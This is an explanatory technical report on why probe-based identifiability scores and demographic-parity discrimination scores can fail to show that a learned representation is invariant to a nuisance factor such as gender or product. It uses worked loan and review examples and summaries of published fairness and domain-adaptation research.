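# Why identifiability and discrimination scores can fail to show that a learned representation is invariant to a nuisance factor

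## Nuisance factors, representations and four meanings of invariance

In machine learning, a representation is the internal vector that a model computes from its input before it predicts anything. Engineers often want that vector to carry no information about a particular variable, called a nuisance factor, such as the gender of a loan applicant or the product that a customer review discusses. A representation with this property is invariant to the nuisance factor. The vector may have hundreds of unlabelled dimensions, so researchers can't check for invariance by looking at it and report scores instead. Identifiability is the accuracy of a second classifier trained to recover the nuisance factor from the representation. Discrimination is the gap between groups in how often the model predicts a given label. Researchers commonly take low values of either score as evidence of invariance, but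 in *Learning Invariant Representations for Sentiment Analysis*, Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2019) saw "no consensus on how to measure invariance" and argued that both scores may miss what matters. Part of the problem is that "invariance" has at least four meanings, and in the cases people care about, a representation can be invariant in one sense but not another.

### The set-up and two examples

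Let X be the input, Y the true label and S the nuisance factor. An encoder computes the representation H from X, and a classifier computes the prediction Ŷ from H. The classifier receives only H, so it can use only the information about X that the encoder kept (X → H → Ŷ). As Zhao and Gordon (2019) point out in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, even a linear classifier fits this description, with an encoder that copies the input. All five variables are random, so we can ask whether H and S are independent, meaning that H has the same distribution at every value of S.

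Suppose a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. X is the applicant's file, Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise, and S is gender. In a second example, a model reads a product review (X) and predicts whether it is positive or negative (Y), and S is the product. Bouvier and colleagues studied the second example on Amazon and Yelp reviews, keeping the 50 most-reviewed products in each dataset. They wanted a sentiment model that does not learn from Amazon's users that Star Wars films are good, because a model that learned this might score a scathing review of a Star Wars film too positively.

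The terminology depends on the application. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) call the variable S "sensitive" when the concern is fairness and "nuisance" when the concern is performance in a new domain, but they use the same method to remove it from the representation in both cases.

Deleting S from the input does little good in the loan model, because other columns correlate with gender and many weak clues add up to a strong one. The review model has no column for S that could be deleted, because information about the product is spread through the words of the review.

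### Why people want invariance

The fairness motive comes from a division of labour between the party that builds a representation and the party that uses it. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, imagined an impartial party that maps individuals to representations and a vendor who may classify people only through those representations. Their encoder assigns each person, with some probability, to one of a set of prototypes, and they trained it so that members of the protected group and everyone else would be assigned to each prototype at the same rate. If they are, the vendor cannot use the prototypes to tell the groups apart. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, describe the same split between a data producer and a data consumer, and say it matters in loan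 underwriting, hiring and criminal sentencing. The producer does not know what the consumers will predict or which model they will use, so checking one classifier is not enough, and the producer needs a statement about H itself.

Privacy raises the same problem. A company may send representations over a network instead of raw data, but Klein and Nabi (2025) note in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* that representations can still leak sensitive information. Here the unknown consumer is an attacker, who will train whatever classifier works best.

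Transfer to new domains has a somewhat different goal. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes the classical approach as aligning features across domains so that a model trained on labelled data from one domain will work on unlabelled data from another. No adversary is trying to recover the domain, and invariance is a means of keeping the model accurate in the new domain.

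### Four properties

These motives lead to different demands:

1. Marginal independence, H ⊥ S. The representation has the same distribution at every value of S. Pool all the men's vectors and all the women's vectors, and the two clouds coincide.
2. Conditional independence, H ⊥ S | Y. The clouds coincide among people who repay, and again among people who default. The pooled clouds may still differ.
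3. Demographic parity, Ŷ ⊥ S. Only the predictions have to match, so the bank approves the same share of men as of women.
4. Stable accuracy. The model stays equally accurate when the link between S and Y changes, for example when a review model trained on mostly favourable Star Wars reviews meets a batch in which half are hostile.

Louizos and colleagues use "invariance" for marginal independence, and that is the plain sense of the word.

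Marginal independence implies demographic parity, because the classifier computes Ŷ from H alone, so if H is independent of S, Ŷ is too. Demographic parity does not imply marginal independence, since a bank can approve equal shares of men and women using a representation that separates them perfectly. None of the other relations is this simple. The relation between marginal and conditional independence causes the most confusion, because both sound as if they mean that S has been removed from H.

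### Why marginal and conditional independence conflict

Suppose the bank has as many male as female applicants, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women repay. The encoder outputs a single bit H, which is 1 for a strong file and 0 for a weak one. Here are two possible encoders.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share who repay | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Encoder A: share with H = 1 among those who repay | 0.80 | 0.80 |
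| Encoder A: share with H = 1 among those who default | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Encoder A: share with H = 1 overall | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Encoder B: share with H = 1 among those who repay | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Encoder B: share with H = 1 among those who default | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Encoder B: share with H = 1 overall | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Encoder A satisfies conditional independence but violates marginal independence. It treats men and women with the same outcome alike, but more of the men repay, so more of the men get a 1. Encoder B equalises the totals, which it can do only by treating men and women with the same outcome differently.

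No cleverer encoder escapes this. Let E be any event concerning H, with probability a among repayers and b among defaulters. Under conditional independence a and b are the same for both genders, so a group with repayment rate p shows E with probability b + p(a − b), and the difference between the groups is

(p_men − p_women) × (a − b).

Marginal independence requires this product to be zero for every event E. Either the two repayment rates are equal, or a = b throughout, in which case H carries no information about repayment. (With three or more labels the differences can occasionally cancel, but an engineer would have to be lucky.)

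Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove the same result for predictions, where conditional independence is called equalized odds. In their hypothetical example of a mortgage bank, a third of 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, compared with a tenth of 2,000 young workers. A classifier that accepts 70% of good payers and 30% of bad payers in each group accepts 43% of the experienced workers but only 34% of the young. The bank could accept 30% of each group while still accepting 70% of good payers, but it would then wrongly accept 10% of the experienced bad payers and about 26% of the young ones. One of their classifiers meets every criterion at once, but it does so by accepting 30% of good and bad payers alike in both groups, so it is useless for distinguishing them.

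### Two ways to measure dependence

Encoder A violates marginal independence, but by how much? Two measures are standard.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. For encoder A:

- Men get H = 1 with probability 0.56, and women with probability 0.44.
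- No event separates the groups better, so the distance is 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12.

With 50 products there are many pairs of distributions to compare. A natural choice is to report the worst pair, as Luo and colleagues do for gaps in predictions.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing H removes from uncertainty about S. It is zero exactly when H and S are independent. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which comes to 1 bit for an even split between men and women and about 5.6 bits for 50 equally common products. For encoder A:

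- Seeing H = 1 shifts the split to 56:44, and seeing H = 0 shifts it to 44:56; the entropy of either is 0.990 bits.
- The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.990 = 0.010 bits.

The measures use different scales, so one auditor may report a hundredth of a bit and another a gap of twelve percentage points for the same encoder.

### What independence costs in accuracy

If the bank approves everyone with H = 1, its decision is right for 80% of applicants with encoder A and 74% with encoder B. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Zhao and Gordon prove that when a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates (the shares whose true label is positive). Parity means both groups have the same approval rate q. In a group where a share p repays, the classifier must be wrong for at least a share |p − q|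 of the people, so for any q the two error rates add up to at least |p_men − p_women|. Marginal independence implies parity, so the bound applies to it too.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Zhao and Gordon tested it on the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn at least $50,000. The bound is thus 0.197. An ordinary network already had group errors summing to 0.275, so the theorem did not require any increase. They then added adversarial training, which trains the encoder against a second network that predicts gender from the last hidden layer. At a moderate setting, the gap in predictions fell from 0.189 to 0.032, while overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. At the strongest setting, the gap fell only slightly further, to 0.028, and error rose to 20.1%. The theorem does rule out a perfect predictor whenever base rates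 differ.

Conditional independence, unlike marginal independence, allows a representation to predict the label perfectly even when base rates differ. An encoder that output only the true label would satisfy it, so *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) stresses that equalized odds leaves the perfect classifier available. The same encoder would violate marginal independence by the full difference in base rates. A good representation of Y carries information about S because Y does. Louizos and colleagues observed during training that when the label correlates with the sensitive variable, information about S can "leak" into a representation designed to exclude it.

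### When the link between S and Y changes

Independence depends on the population as well as the encoder. Suppose the bank moves to a region where the repayment rates are reversed, 40% for men and 60% for women, while the files of repayers and defaulters of each gender look as they did before. Encoder A still gives the right answer for 80% of applicants. Encoder B now gives H = 1 to 40% of men and 60% of women, so H is no longer marginally independent of gender, even though the encoder hasn't changed. Encoder B's accuracy rises from 74% to 76%, but marginal independence doesn't guarantee that such a change will be small or upward. Conditional independence does guarantee stable accuracy under this kind of change, provided that the overall share of repayers stays the same. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) cites a proof of the corresponding failure in domain adaptation,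 that aligning the marginal distributions goes wrong when label frequencies differ between domains.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether to require conditional or marginal independence depends on how the data came about. Conditional independence is appropriate where the label shapes the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating. Marginal independence is appropriate where the text shapes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and some outside cause links the nuisance factor S to the label Y. In the paper's helpfulness experiment, the nuisance factor was the review's sentiment. An ordinary model trained on data where positive sentiment mostly went with unhelpful votes did worse than chance when that association was strongly reversed. Penalising marginal dependence made accuracy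 more stable but somewhat lowered it on the original data. On a task where the label shaped the text, the same penalty was the wrong one and made the model more sensitive to swapped sentiment words.

Veitch and colleagues wanted counterfactual invariance, which is stricter than any of the four properties. It requires that the prediction for a given review would have been the same if S had been different and all else equal. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that counterfactual invariance implies conditional independence, but that conditional independence does not indicate how nearly counterfactual invariance holds. Scores computed from ordinary data cannot determine whether it holds, because each review comes with only one product and each applicant with only one gender.

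The scores may answer a narrower question. Identifiability compares H with S and doesn't use Y, so it appears to concern marginal independence. Discrimination compares Ŷ with S, so it measures demographic parity for one classifier. Yet people cite low scores to support much broader hopes, such as that no later user can discriminate or that the model will still work in a new market. Which of the four properties does a low score support?

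## How the identifiability metric is computed and read

If H and S are independent, no classifier can predict S from H any better than S could be guessed without H. To test for identifiability, a researcher trains a classifier (the probe) to recover S from H and checks whether it beats that guess. If it clearly does, H and S are dependent. Failure to beat the guess is much harder to interpret, and it is the result that people usually hope to report.

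### The procedure

For the loan model, an auditor would do the following:

1. Freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run the encoder on applicants of known gender, and store H and S for each.
3. Divide these pairs into two parts, and train the probe on one part to predict S from H.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare the result with the score of a guess, and with the score of a probe trained on the raw input X.

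Encoder A from the loan example gives H = 1 to 56% of men and 44% of women. The best probe for it predicts "man" when H = 1 and "woman" when H = 0, and is right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No probe does better than 50% for encoder B.

The auditor freezes the encoder because otherwise the updates that improve the probe would also train the encoder to put gender information into H. The auditor scores the probe on held-out data because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. A linear probe with more dimensions than training examples can usually fit even random labels, so its accuracy on those examples doesn't show whether H encodes gender.

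Researchers differ on where the probe's data should come from. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, set aside an audit set that they did not use to train the encoder. Machado de Freitas and Geiger (2022), in *FUNCK*, divided the encoder's test set into five parts, trained a logistic regression and a random forest on four of them, and scored both on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had been used once for scoring, then reported the median of the five scores.

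A probe's accuracy on the representation is hard to interpret without two baselines, its accuracy on the raw data and the accuracy of guessing. Louizos and colleagues tested their method on photographs of faces lit from five directions, with the direction as S. A logistic probe recovered the direction from the raw images 96.1% of the time and from the representation 56.5% of the time. If the five directions are about equally common, guessing would be right only about 20% of the time, so the representation still holds a good deal of information about the lighting despite the large drop.

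When S and Y are correlated, it also helps to know how well Y alone predicts S. In the loan example, an auditor who knew only whether each applicant repaid, and answered "man" for those who did, would be right 60% of the time. Encoder A's 56% is below that, so the score is no evidence that H contains information about gender beyond what it contains about repayment. Creager and colleagues computed a similar baseline on synthetic images in which the sensitive attribute, an object's shape, correlated with its position. They trained a classifier to predict the shape from the other known properties of each image, without the image itself.

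"Identifiability" has a second meaning in neighbouring research. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the recovery of the true factors that generated the data, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. In the paper's example, sensors record an electrical circuit, and an encoder succeeds if its separate coordinates track temperature, resistance, current and voltage. A high score is desirable in this sense. One of the usual metrics comes from a linear probe that predicts the true factors from the representation, so two papers may use almost the same computation even though the desired results are opposite. In this report, the word always means the accuracy of a probe for S, as it does for Bouvier and colleagues.

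### From sAcc to proxy A-distance

Zemel and colleagues reported an early version of the score, which they called sAcc. They gave each of their encoder's prototypes a weight uₖ and predicted membership of the protected group with a weighted sum, in which Mₙₖ is the probability that the encoder assigns person n to prototype k:

ŝₙ = Σₖ Mₙₖ uₖ

sAcc = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ |sₙ − ŝₙ|

A fractional prediction gets partial credit, so a prediction of 0.7 for a member of the protected group adds 0.7 to the total. Zemel and colleagues fitted the weights to maximize sAcc. They compared the result with a floor of 0.5, for random guessing, and a ceiling from a linear predictor that used every input column except S. The score dropped substantially towards the floor on all three datasets, but they warned that the finding "is specific to the method of predicting S". Louizos and colleagues later tried a random forest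 on representations from the same method and recovered sensitive information on two of those three datasets.

The floor of 0.5, the accuracy of a coin flip, is also too low when the groups differ in size. A probe can then score above 0.5 without any information from H by learning to always name the larger group.

Researchers in domain adaptation arrived at the same procedure from a theorem. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues wanted to bound a model's error in a new domain by its error in the old one plus a distance between the two domains' representations. They used the A-distance because the more natural choice, total variation distance, can't be computed from a finite sample of real-valued data. The A-distance is twice the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event in a restricted collection, in this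 case the events that a linear classifier can pick out.

A little algebra connects this distance to a probe. Suppose a classifier answers "old domain" whenever event E occurs, and the test data contain equally many examples from each domain. Its error is

½ [1 − P_old(E) + P_new(E)],

so the difference P_old(E) − P_new(E) equals 1 − 2 × error. Doubling it gives the proxy A-distance:

2 (1 − 2 × error).

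The value is 0 when the probe does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no errors. For encoder A, with men and women as the domains, the value is 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, twice the total variation distance of 0.12.

Ben-David and colleagues tried this on a program that labels words with their parts of speech, with financial news as the old domain and biomedical abstracts as the new one. They compared the original features, a random projection of them to 200 dimensions, and a representation designed for adaptation. The probe accuracies below are calculated from the formula.

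| Representation | Proxy A-distance | Probe accuracy | Labelling error in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 1.796 | 94.9% | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.223 | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| Designed for adaptation | 0.211 | 55.3% | 21.6% |

The random projection hides the domain almost as well as the designed representation, but it does this by scrambling all the information, so the resulting program mislabels more than half the words. A low score for S is therefore informative only if the author also reports how well H predicts Y.

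Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, computed the proxy by training a classifier on one subset of the data and measuring its error on the other. Louizos and colleagues then found lower distances for their own representation than for Ganin's, but they used logistic regression for theirs, while Ganin's figures came from a support vector machine. Both probes are linear, so the difference may be slight, but Zemel's warning applies, and part of any gap between the scores could come from the probes.

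### The procedure in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still compute all these scores and sometimes interpret them generously. *SuperCM* (2025), which adds a clustering step to training, reports lowering the proxy A-distance between two image domains from 1.98 to 1.92. The paper presents this statistically significant change as alignment of the two domains. By the formula, a distance of 1.92 means that the probe still identified the correct domain 98% of the time, down from 99.5%.

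*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used linear probes and scored them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing scores 0.5. The AUC for the sensitive attribute was 0.746 on an ordinary model's representation and 0.542 on that of a model trained to hide the attribute. The researchers also trained probes for the label Y to check that their method had removed the sensitive attribute without degrading the rest of the representation, a control that would have detected the random projection.

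*Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a logistic probe that predicts which of six demographic groups an image belongs to, cross-validated on 4,713 images balanced across the groups. The paper treats lower accuracy as more invariance "in this specific sense", and reports that its own method did not score as the most invariant. The four models' representations differed in size, so the researchers first compressed each to 50 dimensions. This gives the probe the same number of inputs from each model, but the probe cannot use any group information that the compression discards.

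Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained five probes on data held out for the purpose. They point out that the score depends on the evaluation data as well as the model. For example, Encoder B's best probe scores 50% in the original region but 60% in the region where the repayment rates are reversed.

Parikh and colleagues also computed a version of the score that conditions on the label, which relates to conditional independence. On Dutch census data, an ordinary model scored 0.77 on both versions. When they enforced marginal independence, the usual score fell to 0.52, while the conditional one rose slightly to 0.79. Among people with the same label, the groups were still as easy to tell apart as before, but an auditor who saw only the usual score would conclude that the model had almost stopped encoding group membership.

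### Why every probe gives a lower bound

The accuracy of the best possible rule for guessing S from H depends only on how H and S are jointly distributed. Any probe is one such rule, so apart from sampling error, its score is a lower bound on that best accuracy. When S has two equally common values, the best accuracy is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of H for the two values. So if a probe is right 60% of the time, d is at least 0.2.

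This makes some "near-chance" results less reassuring. Louizos and colleagues trained probes to tell which of two product categories an Amazon review came from, for twelve ordered pairs of categories. Their logistic probe scored between 56.2% and 59.9%, which they described as "towards random chance". The highest score implies that some event concerning H is about 20 percentage points more likely in one category than in the other. Their random forest can represent more complicated rules, but it scored lower than the logistic probe on all twelve pairs, between 53.3% and 56.2%. The representation would have looked more invariant if they had tried only the forest.

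*Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) examined representations of skin-lesion photographs from two collections. Eight standard scores for spotting unfamiliar images, such as the distance to the nearest training examples, separated the collections no better than chance, but three probes trained to tell the collections apart reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.81 on the same representations.

The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues bounds the error in the new domain by a sum that includes the error in the old domain and the A-distance. An imperfect probe can underestimate the A-distance, which can make the calculated bound too low. Finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general, so Ben-David and colleagues minimised a more convenient quantity and acknowledged that the result gives no valid upper bound on the error in the new domain. How far a probe falls short of the best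 classifier depends on the kind of probe and on whether someone trained the encoder to defeat it.

### Why accuracy is a coarse scale

H and S can be strongly dependent even when the best possible probe does no better than guessing. The next two examples are invented.

Suppose S = 1 for 10% of people, perhaps those with a rare medical condition. One bit of H is 1 for 80% of them and for 10% of everyone else. Seeing that bit raises the probability of the condition from 10% to 47%. But 47% is still less than half, so the most accurate rule answers "no condition" for everybody and is right 90% of the time, exactly like someone who has never seen H. Other scores give a very different picture, among them balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probe's accuracies within each group:

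| Score | Without H | With H |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Best balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Remaining uncertainty about S | 0.47 bits | 0.31 bits |

The mutual information is about 0.16 bits, a third of all the uncertainty there was.

Accuracy also understates dependence when S has many values. With 50 equally common products, a random guess is right 2% of the time. Suppose H reveals only which half of the catalogue a product belongs to. That is a full bit of information, as much as it would take to determine an applicant's gender, but a probe must still choose among 25 products, so its accuracy rises only to 4%.

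If the best possible probe has accuracy a on n equally common values, the mutual information can be as high as log₂(n × a) bits. Bouvier and colleagues found that a probe for the product was less than two percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common product. If their 50 products were about equally common, and no probe could do better, that result is compatible with anything from no information about the product to almost one bit.

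### A test on speakers' identities

Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR* (automatic speech recognition), showed how badly closed-set accuracy can mislead. They imagined a phone that runs the encoder and sends only H to a server, which transcribes the speech. They used adversarial training to hide the nuisance factor, the speaker's identity, and measured in two ways how much of it remained in H.

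For speaker classification, Srivastava and colleagues trained a probe on 251 speakers and tested it on two new recordings from each, 502 in total. Guessing would be right 0.4% of the time. Speaker verification is closer to what a real attacker would do. The attacker has about a minute of a suspect's speech and must decide whether another recording comes from the same person. This test used 29 people who were absent from the training data, with 997 genuine pairings and 20,653 false ones. The reported metric is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the attacker's false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower rate means a more successful attack.

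| What the attacker receives | Classification accuracy | Verification error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard acoustic features | 93.1% | 5.72% |
| H, trained only for transcription | 46.3% | 23.07% |
| H, moderate adversarial training | 6.4% | 21.97% |
| H, strong adversarial training | 2.5% | 19.56% |

Adversarial training appeared to remove almost all information about the speaker when measured by classification, but it made speakers slightly easier to recognise when measured by verification. The verification error fell for both men and women, and the word error rate of the transcripts rose from 10.9% to 12.5%, so users would have had less accurate transcripts with no gain in privacy.

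Srivastava and colleagues suggested several explanations: the adversary was trained on classification but not verification, it may have been too small, or it may have been trained on too few speakers. The attackers also had different amounts of training data. The verification system was trained on nearly 374,000 recordings, including copies with added noise, and the classification probe on about 27,500. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of changing the task, but it does show that the low accuracy was not evidence of anonymity. Even taken at face value, 2.5% is six times the guessing rate, and the representation could still carry up to 2.6 of the 8 bits needed to identify one of the 251 speakers.

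### Better scores

Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of always naming the larger group. For two groups of any size, its best possible value is (1 + d)/2, which depends only on the total variation distance d. But the auditor has to train or adjust the probe for it. In the medical example, an ordinary probe always estimates the probability of the condition as below 50%, so it always answers "no condition" and its balanced accuracy is 50%. To reach 85%, the auditor must either give the rare group more weight in training or lower the threshold to 10%. AUC avoids this problem by using the ranking of the probe's estimates instead of a threshold, but it applies most naturally to two groups. Neither score helps with the 50 products. The products are equally common, so balanced accuracy is 4%, the same as plain accuracy.

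Cross-entropy copes with both examples. It is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the probe gave to the true value of S, and it measures the uncertainty that remains after the probe has used H. Cross-entropy can never be lower, on average, than the true remaining uncertainty, so

mutual information ≥ entropy of S − cross-entropy of the probe.

For the products, the entropy is 5.64 bits and a good probe's cross-entropy is 4.64, so the difference is the missing bit. In the medical example, the difference is the full 0.16 bits. Creager and colleagues scored their audits this way, and Bouvier and colleagues used the same inequality to estimate how much the text of a review reveals about the product. The result is still a lower bound. An overconfident probe can have a cross-entropy above the entropy of S, making the bound negative and uninformative.

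### Small samples

When a probe is trained on few examples and the representation has hundreds of dimensions, the probe overfits and does poorly on new people, so its score falls towards chance even though the representation contains the information. Having few held-out examples also makes the score noisy.

The noise is easy to underestimate. One of the datasets that Machado de Freitas and Geiger used has about 6,000 people, a fifth of them in the test set. Splitting the test set into five parts leaves about 240 people for each score. For an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is then 3.2 percentage points, so an auditor should allow for an error of about 6 points either way, which is as large as encoder A's entire advantage over a guess. The two researchers took the median of several scores, which reduces the noise somewhat, and they found that differences between methods were generally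 clearer on larger datasets.

Small samples can also inflate a score. Joshi and colleagues tested metrics for the other kind of identifiability on random vectors that contained no information. A popular metric, which matches each factor to its best-correlated coordinate, gave higher scores as the number of dimensions grew relative to the number of samples. An auditor who tries many probes and reports the best held-out score runs a similar risk, and needs to confirm that score on unused data.

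Some authors report the uncertainty in their probe scores. In one experiment, Bouvier and colleagues trained a probe to separate the products in the training data from new ones, using ten random divisions of the products. The average scores ranged from 51.7% to 57.6%, with standard deviations of 2.3 to 5.5 points, so most of the differences between datasets could be due to chance. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives paired bootstrap intervals for the difference between two representations' probe scores. The researcher repeatedly draws test examples at random with replacement and records the difference between the two probes' scores on each draw, which cancels out chance variation that affects both probes equally.

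For a claim of invariance, the upper end of the interval matters most. If a probe for two equally common groups scores 54%, with an interval from 48% to 60%, the result is consistent with guessing, and a permutation test might well find no significant dependence. But the result is also consistent with a total variation distance of 0.2 between the two groups' representations. The interval covers only the accuracy of that probe, trained on that amount of data, and a better probe might score above 60%.

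## How the discrimination metric is computed and how it relates to identifiability

An auditor can compute a discrimination score from only a model's predictions and each person's value of S, without training a probe or seeing the representation H. Although the score is computed without H, a short theorem connects it to the identifiability score when S is binary.

### From a signed difference to an absolute one

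The score comes from research on learning from biased data. In *Classifying without discriminating* (2009), Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed to "massage" a training set, changing as little as possible to remove the bias, and then to train a classifier on the result. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, defined the discrimination of a classifier as

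(share of the favoured group predicted positive) − (share of the deprived group predicted positive).

The same formula applies to the labels in a dataset. In their example, four of five male job applicants and two of five female applicants were accepted, so discrimination is 4/5 − 2/5 = 0.4. Relabelling one accepted man as rejected and one rejected woman as accepted makes both acceptance rates 3/5 and reduces the score to zero.

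Kamiran and Calders chose a difference because a statistician testing for bias would start from the same quantity and divide it by its standard error. The test indicates whether chance could explain the gap, whose size is given by the difference. Both matter with ten applicants, because an employer picking six of them at random would pick at least four men about 26% of the time. Kamiran and Calders granted that similar arguments could support a ratio or a measure based on mutual information.

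They also kept the sign, so a classifier that favours the deprived group gets a negative score, and under their definition of optimality a strongly negative score could count as a success. Zemel and colleagues took the absolute value and called the result yDiscrim:

discrimination = | (share of S = 1 predicted positive) − (share of S = 0 predicted positive) |

The discrimination metric ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when the predictions satisfy demographic parity. Zemel and colleagues used it to choose among versions of their model and to report results. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) still uses this idea, designing representations that may depart from parity by a limited amount.

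### A loan example

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for loans, and the bank approves everyone to whom encoder A gives H = 1.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Approved | 336 | 176 |
| Rejected | 264 | 224 |
| Approval rate | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Discrimination is 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12. The group sizes cancel out, and counting rejections instead of approvals gives the same result. The standard error is about 0.03, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller gaps need more caution because the absolute value makes chance differences positive whichever group they favor. With this many applicants, a bank that treated both groups identically would still score about 0.026 on average.

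In the running example, even a perfect classifier would have a discrimination score of 0.20, because 60% of men and 40% of women repay. Bouvier and colleagues therefore also reported discrimination divided by a perfect classifier's score. For a discrimination score of 0.12, this ratio is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6.

The ratio of two groups' selection rates can give a different impression from the discrimination score. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) studied the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which treats a selection process as suspect if one group's selection rate is no more than 80% of the other's. The bank's ratio is 0.44 / 0.56 = 0.79, so it narrowly fails. A bank that approved 2% of men and 1% of women would fail badly, with a ratio of 0.5, but its discrimination score would be only 0.01.

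### Averaged probabilities

Most classifiers produce a probability first and turn it into a decision by applying a threshold. Louizos and colleagues reported two scores, one that counts decisions and one that averages the predicted probabilities within each group and takes the absolute difference. (They describe these loosely as "the probabilities of the correct class", but the natural reading is the probability of the positive label.)

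The counted score can be lower or higher than the averaged score. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%. If its model gives every man a 90% chance and every woman 60%, the bank approves everyone, so the counted score is 0 and the averaged score is 0.3. If the model gives every man 51% and every woman 49%, the bank approves only the men, so the counted score is 1 and the averaged score is 0.02.

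The first kind of disagreement can occur in practice. In the Health dataset that Louizos and colleagues used, 15% of patients went to hospital in the following year, and every classifier seemed to predict "no hospital stay" for every patient. When all predictions are the same, the counted score is zero regardless of what the representation contains.

It isn't always clear which version a paper reports. Zemel and colleagues describe yDiscrim as a difference in the proportion of positive classifications, but the predictions in their formula are fractions between 0 and 1, so the formula, taken literally, averages probabilities.

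### More than two groups

A gap between two groups is not enough to measure discrimination when S is one of 50 products. Kamiran and Calders suggested choosing one value as the deprived group and merging all the others, while Feldman and colleagues compared each group with the majority group.

Bouvier and colleagues define the groups from the data. For each label y, the "protected" group contains the examples whose value of S makes y the most probable label, and the unprotected group contains the rest. "Protected" here means favoured, roughly the opposite of its meaning in discrimination law. The score disc(y) is the absolute difference between the two groups in how often the model predicts y.

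Here is an invented example with four products and 100 reviews of each:

| Product | Truly positive reviews | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 |
| B | 70 | 64 |
| C | 30 | 38 |
| D | 20 | 30 |

For the label "positive", the protected group is products A and B. The model predicts "positive" for 136 of the 200 reviews of A and B and for 68 of the other 200 reviews, so disc(positive) = 0.68 − 0.34 = 0.34. Differences in how the model treats A and B don't affect the score. If every product had as many positive reviews as negative ones, no label would have a protected group and the score would be undefined.

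### The score belongs to a classifier

All these formulas describe the outputs of one classifier. If a bank uses encoder A and approves everyone, its discrimination is 0. If it approves only applicants with H = 1, its discrimination is 0.12, even though the representation is the same.

In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), Madras, Creager and colleagues used adversarial training on health insurance records to build an encoder meant to hide whether a patient was over 70. They then froze the encoder and trained ten new classifiers on its output, each to predict whether a patient had filed a claim for a particular group of conditions. For each classifier, they added the gap between age groups in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates, a measure related to discrimination. Although the encoder was the same, this sum ranged from 0.019 to 0.439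 across tasks.

They also trained an ordinary network with a penalty for unfair predictions on the original task, then reused its internal representation for the ten new tasks. The fairness of the original predictions did not carry over. On average, the new classifiers were about as unfair as those built on a network trained without the penalty.

Someone who publishes a representation therefore needs to know the largest discrimination that any classifier could produce from it.

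### The largest possible discrimination

For binary S, the best probe determines this maximum. If g is any classifier that computes a yes-or-no output from H, then

discrimination of g ≤ 2 × (balanced accuracy of the best probe) − 1.

The right-hand side equals d, the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, because the best balanced accuracy is (1 + d)/2. The proof of the inequality uses g itself as a probe:

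1. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of the groups S = 1 and S = 0 for which g outputs "yes". Suppose first that p₁ is at least p₀.
2. Guess S = 1 whenever g outputs "yes". This guess is right for a share p₁ of the first group and 1 − p₀ of the second, so its balanced accuracy is ½(1 + p₁ − p₀).
3. If p₀ is larger, flip the guess. In both cases the balanced accuracy is ½(1 + discrimination of g).
4. The best probe does at least as well as this one. Rearranging gives the inequality.

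If we use the bank's approvals under encoder A to guess gender, the guess is right for 56% of men and 56% of women, so the discrimination score is 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12.

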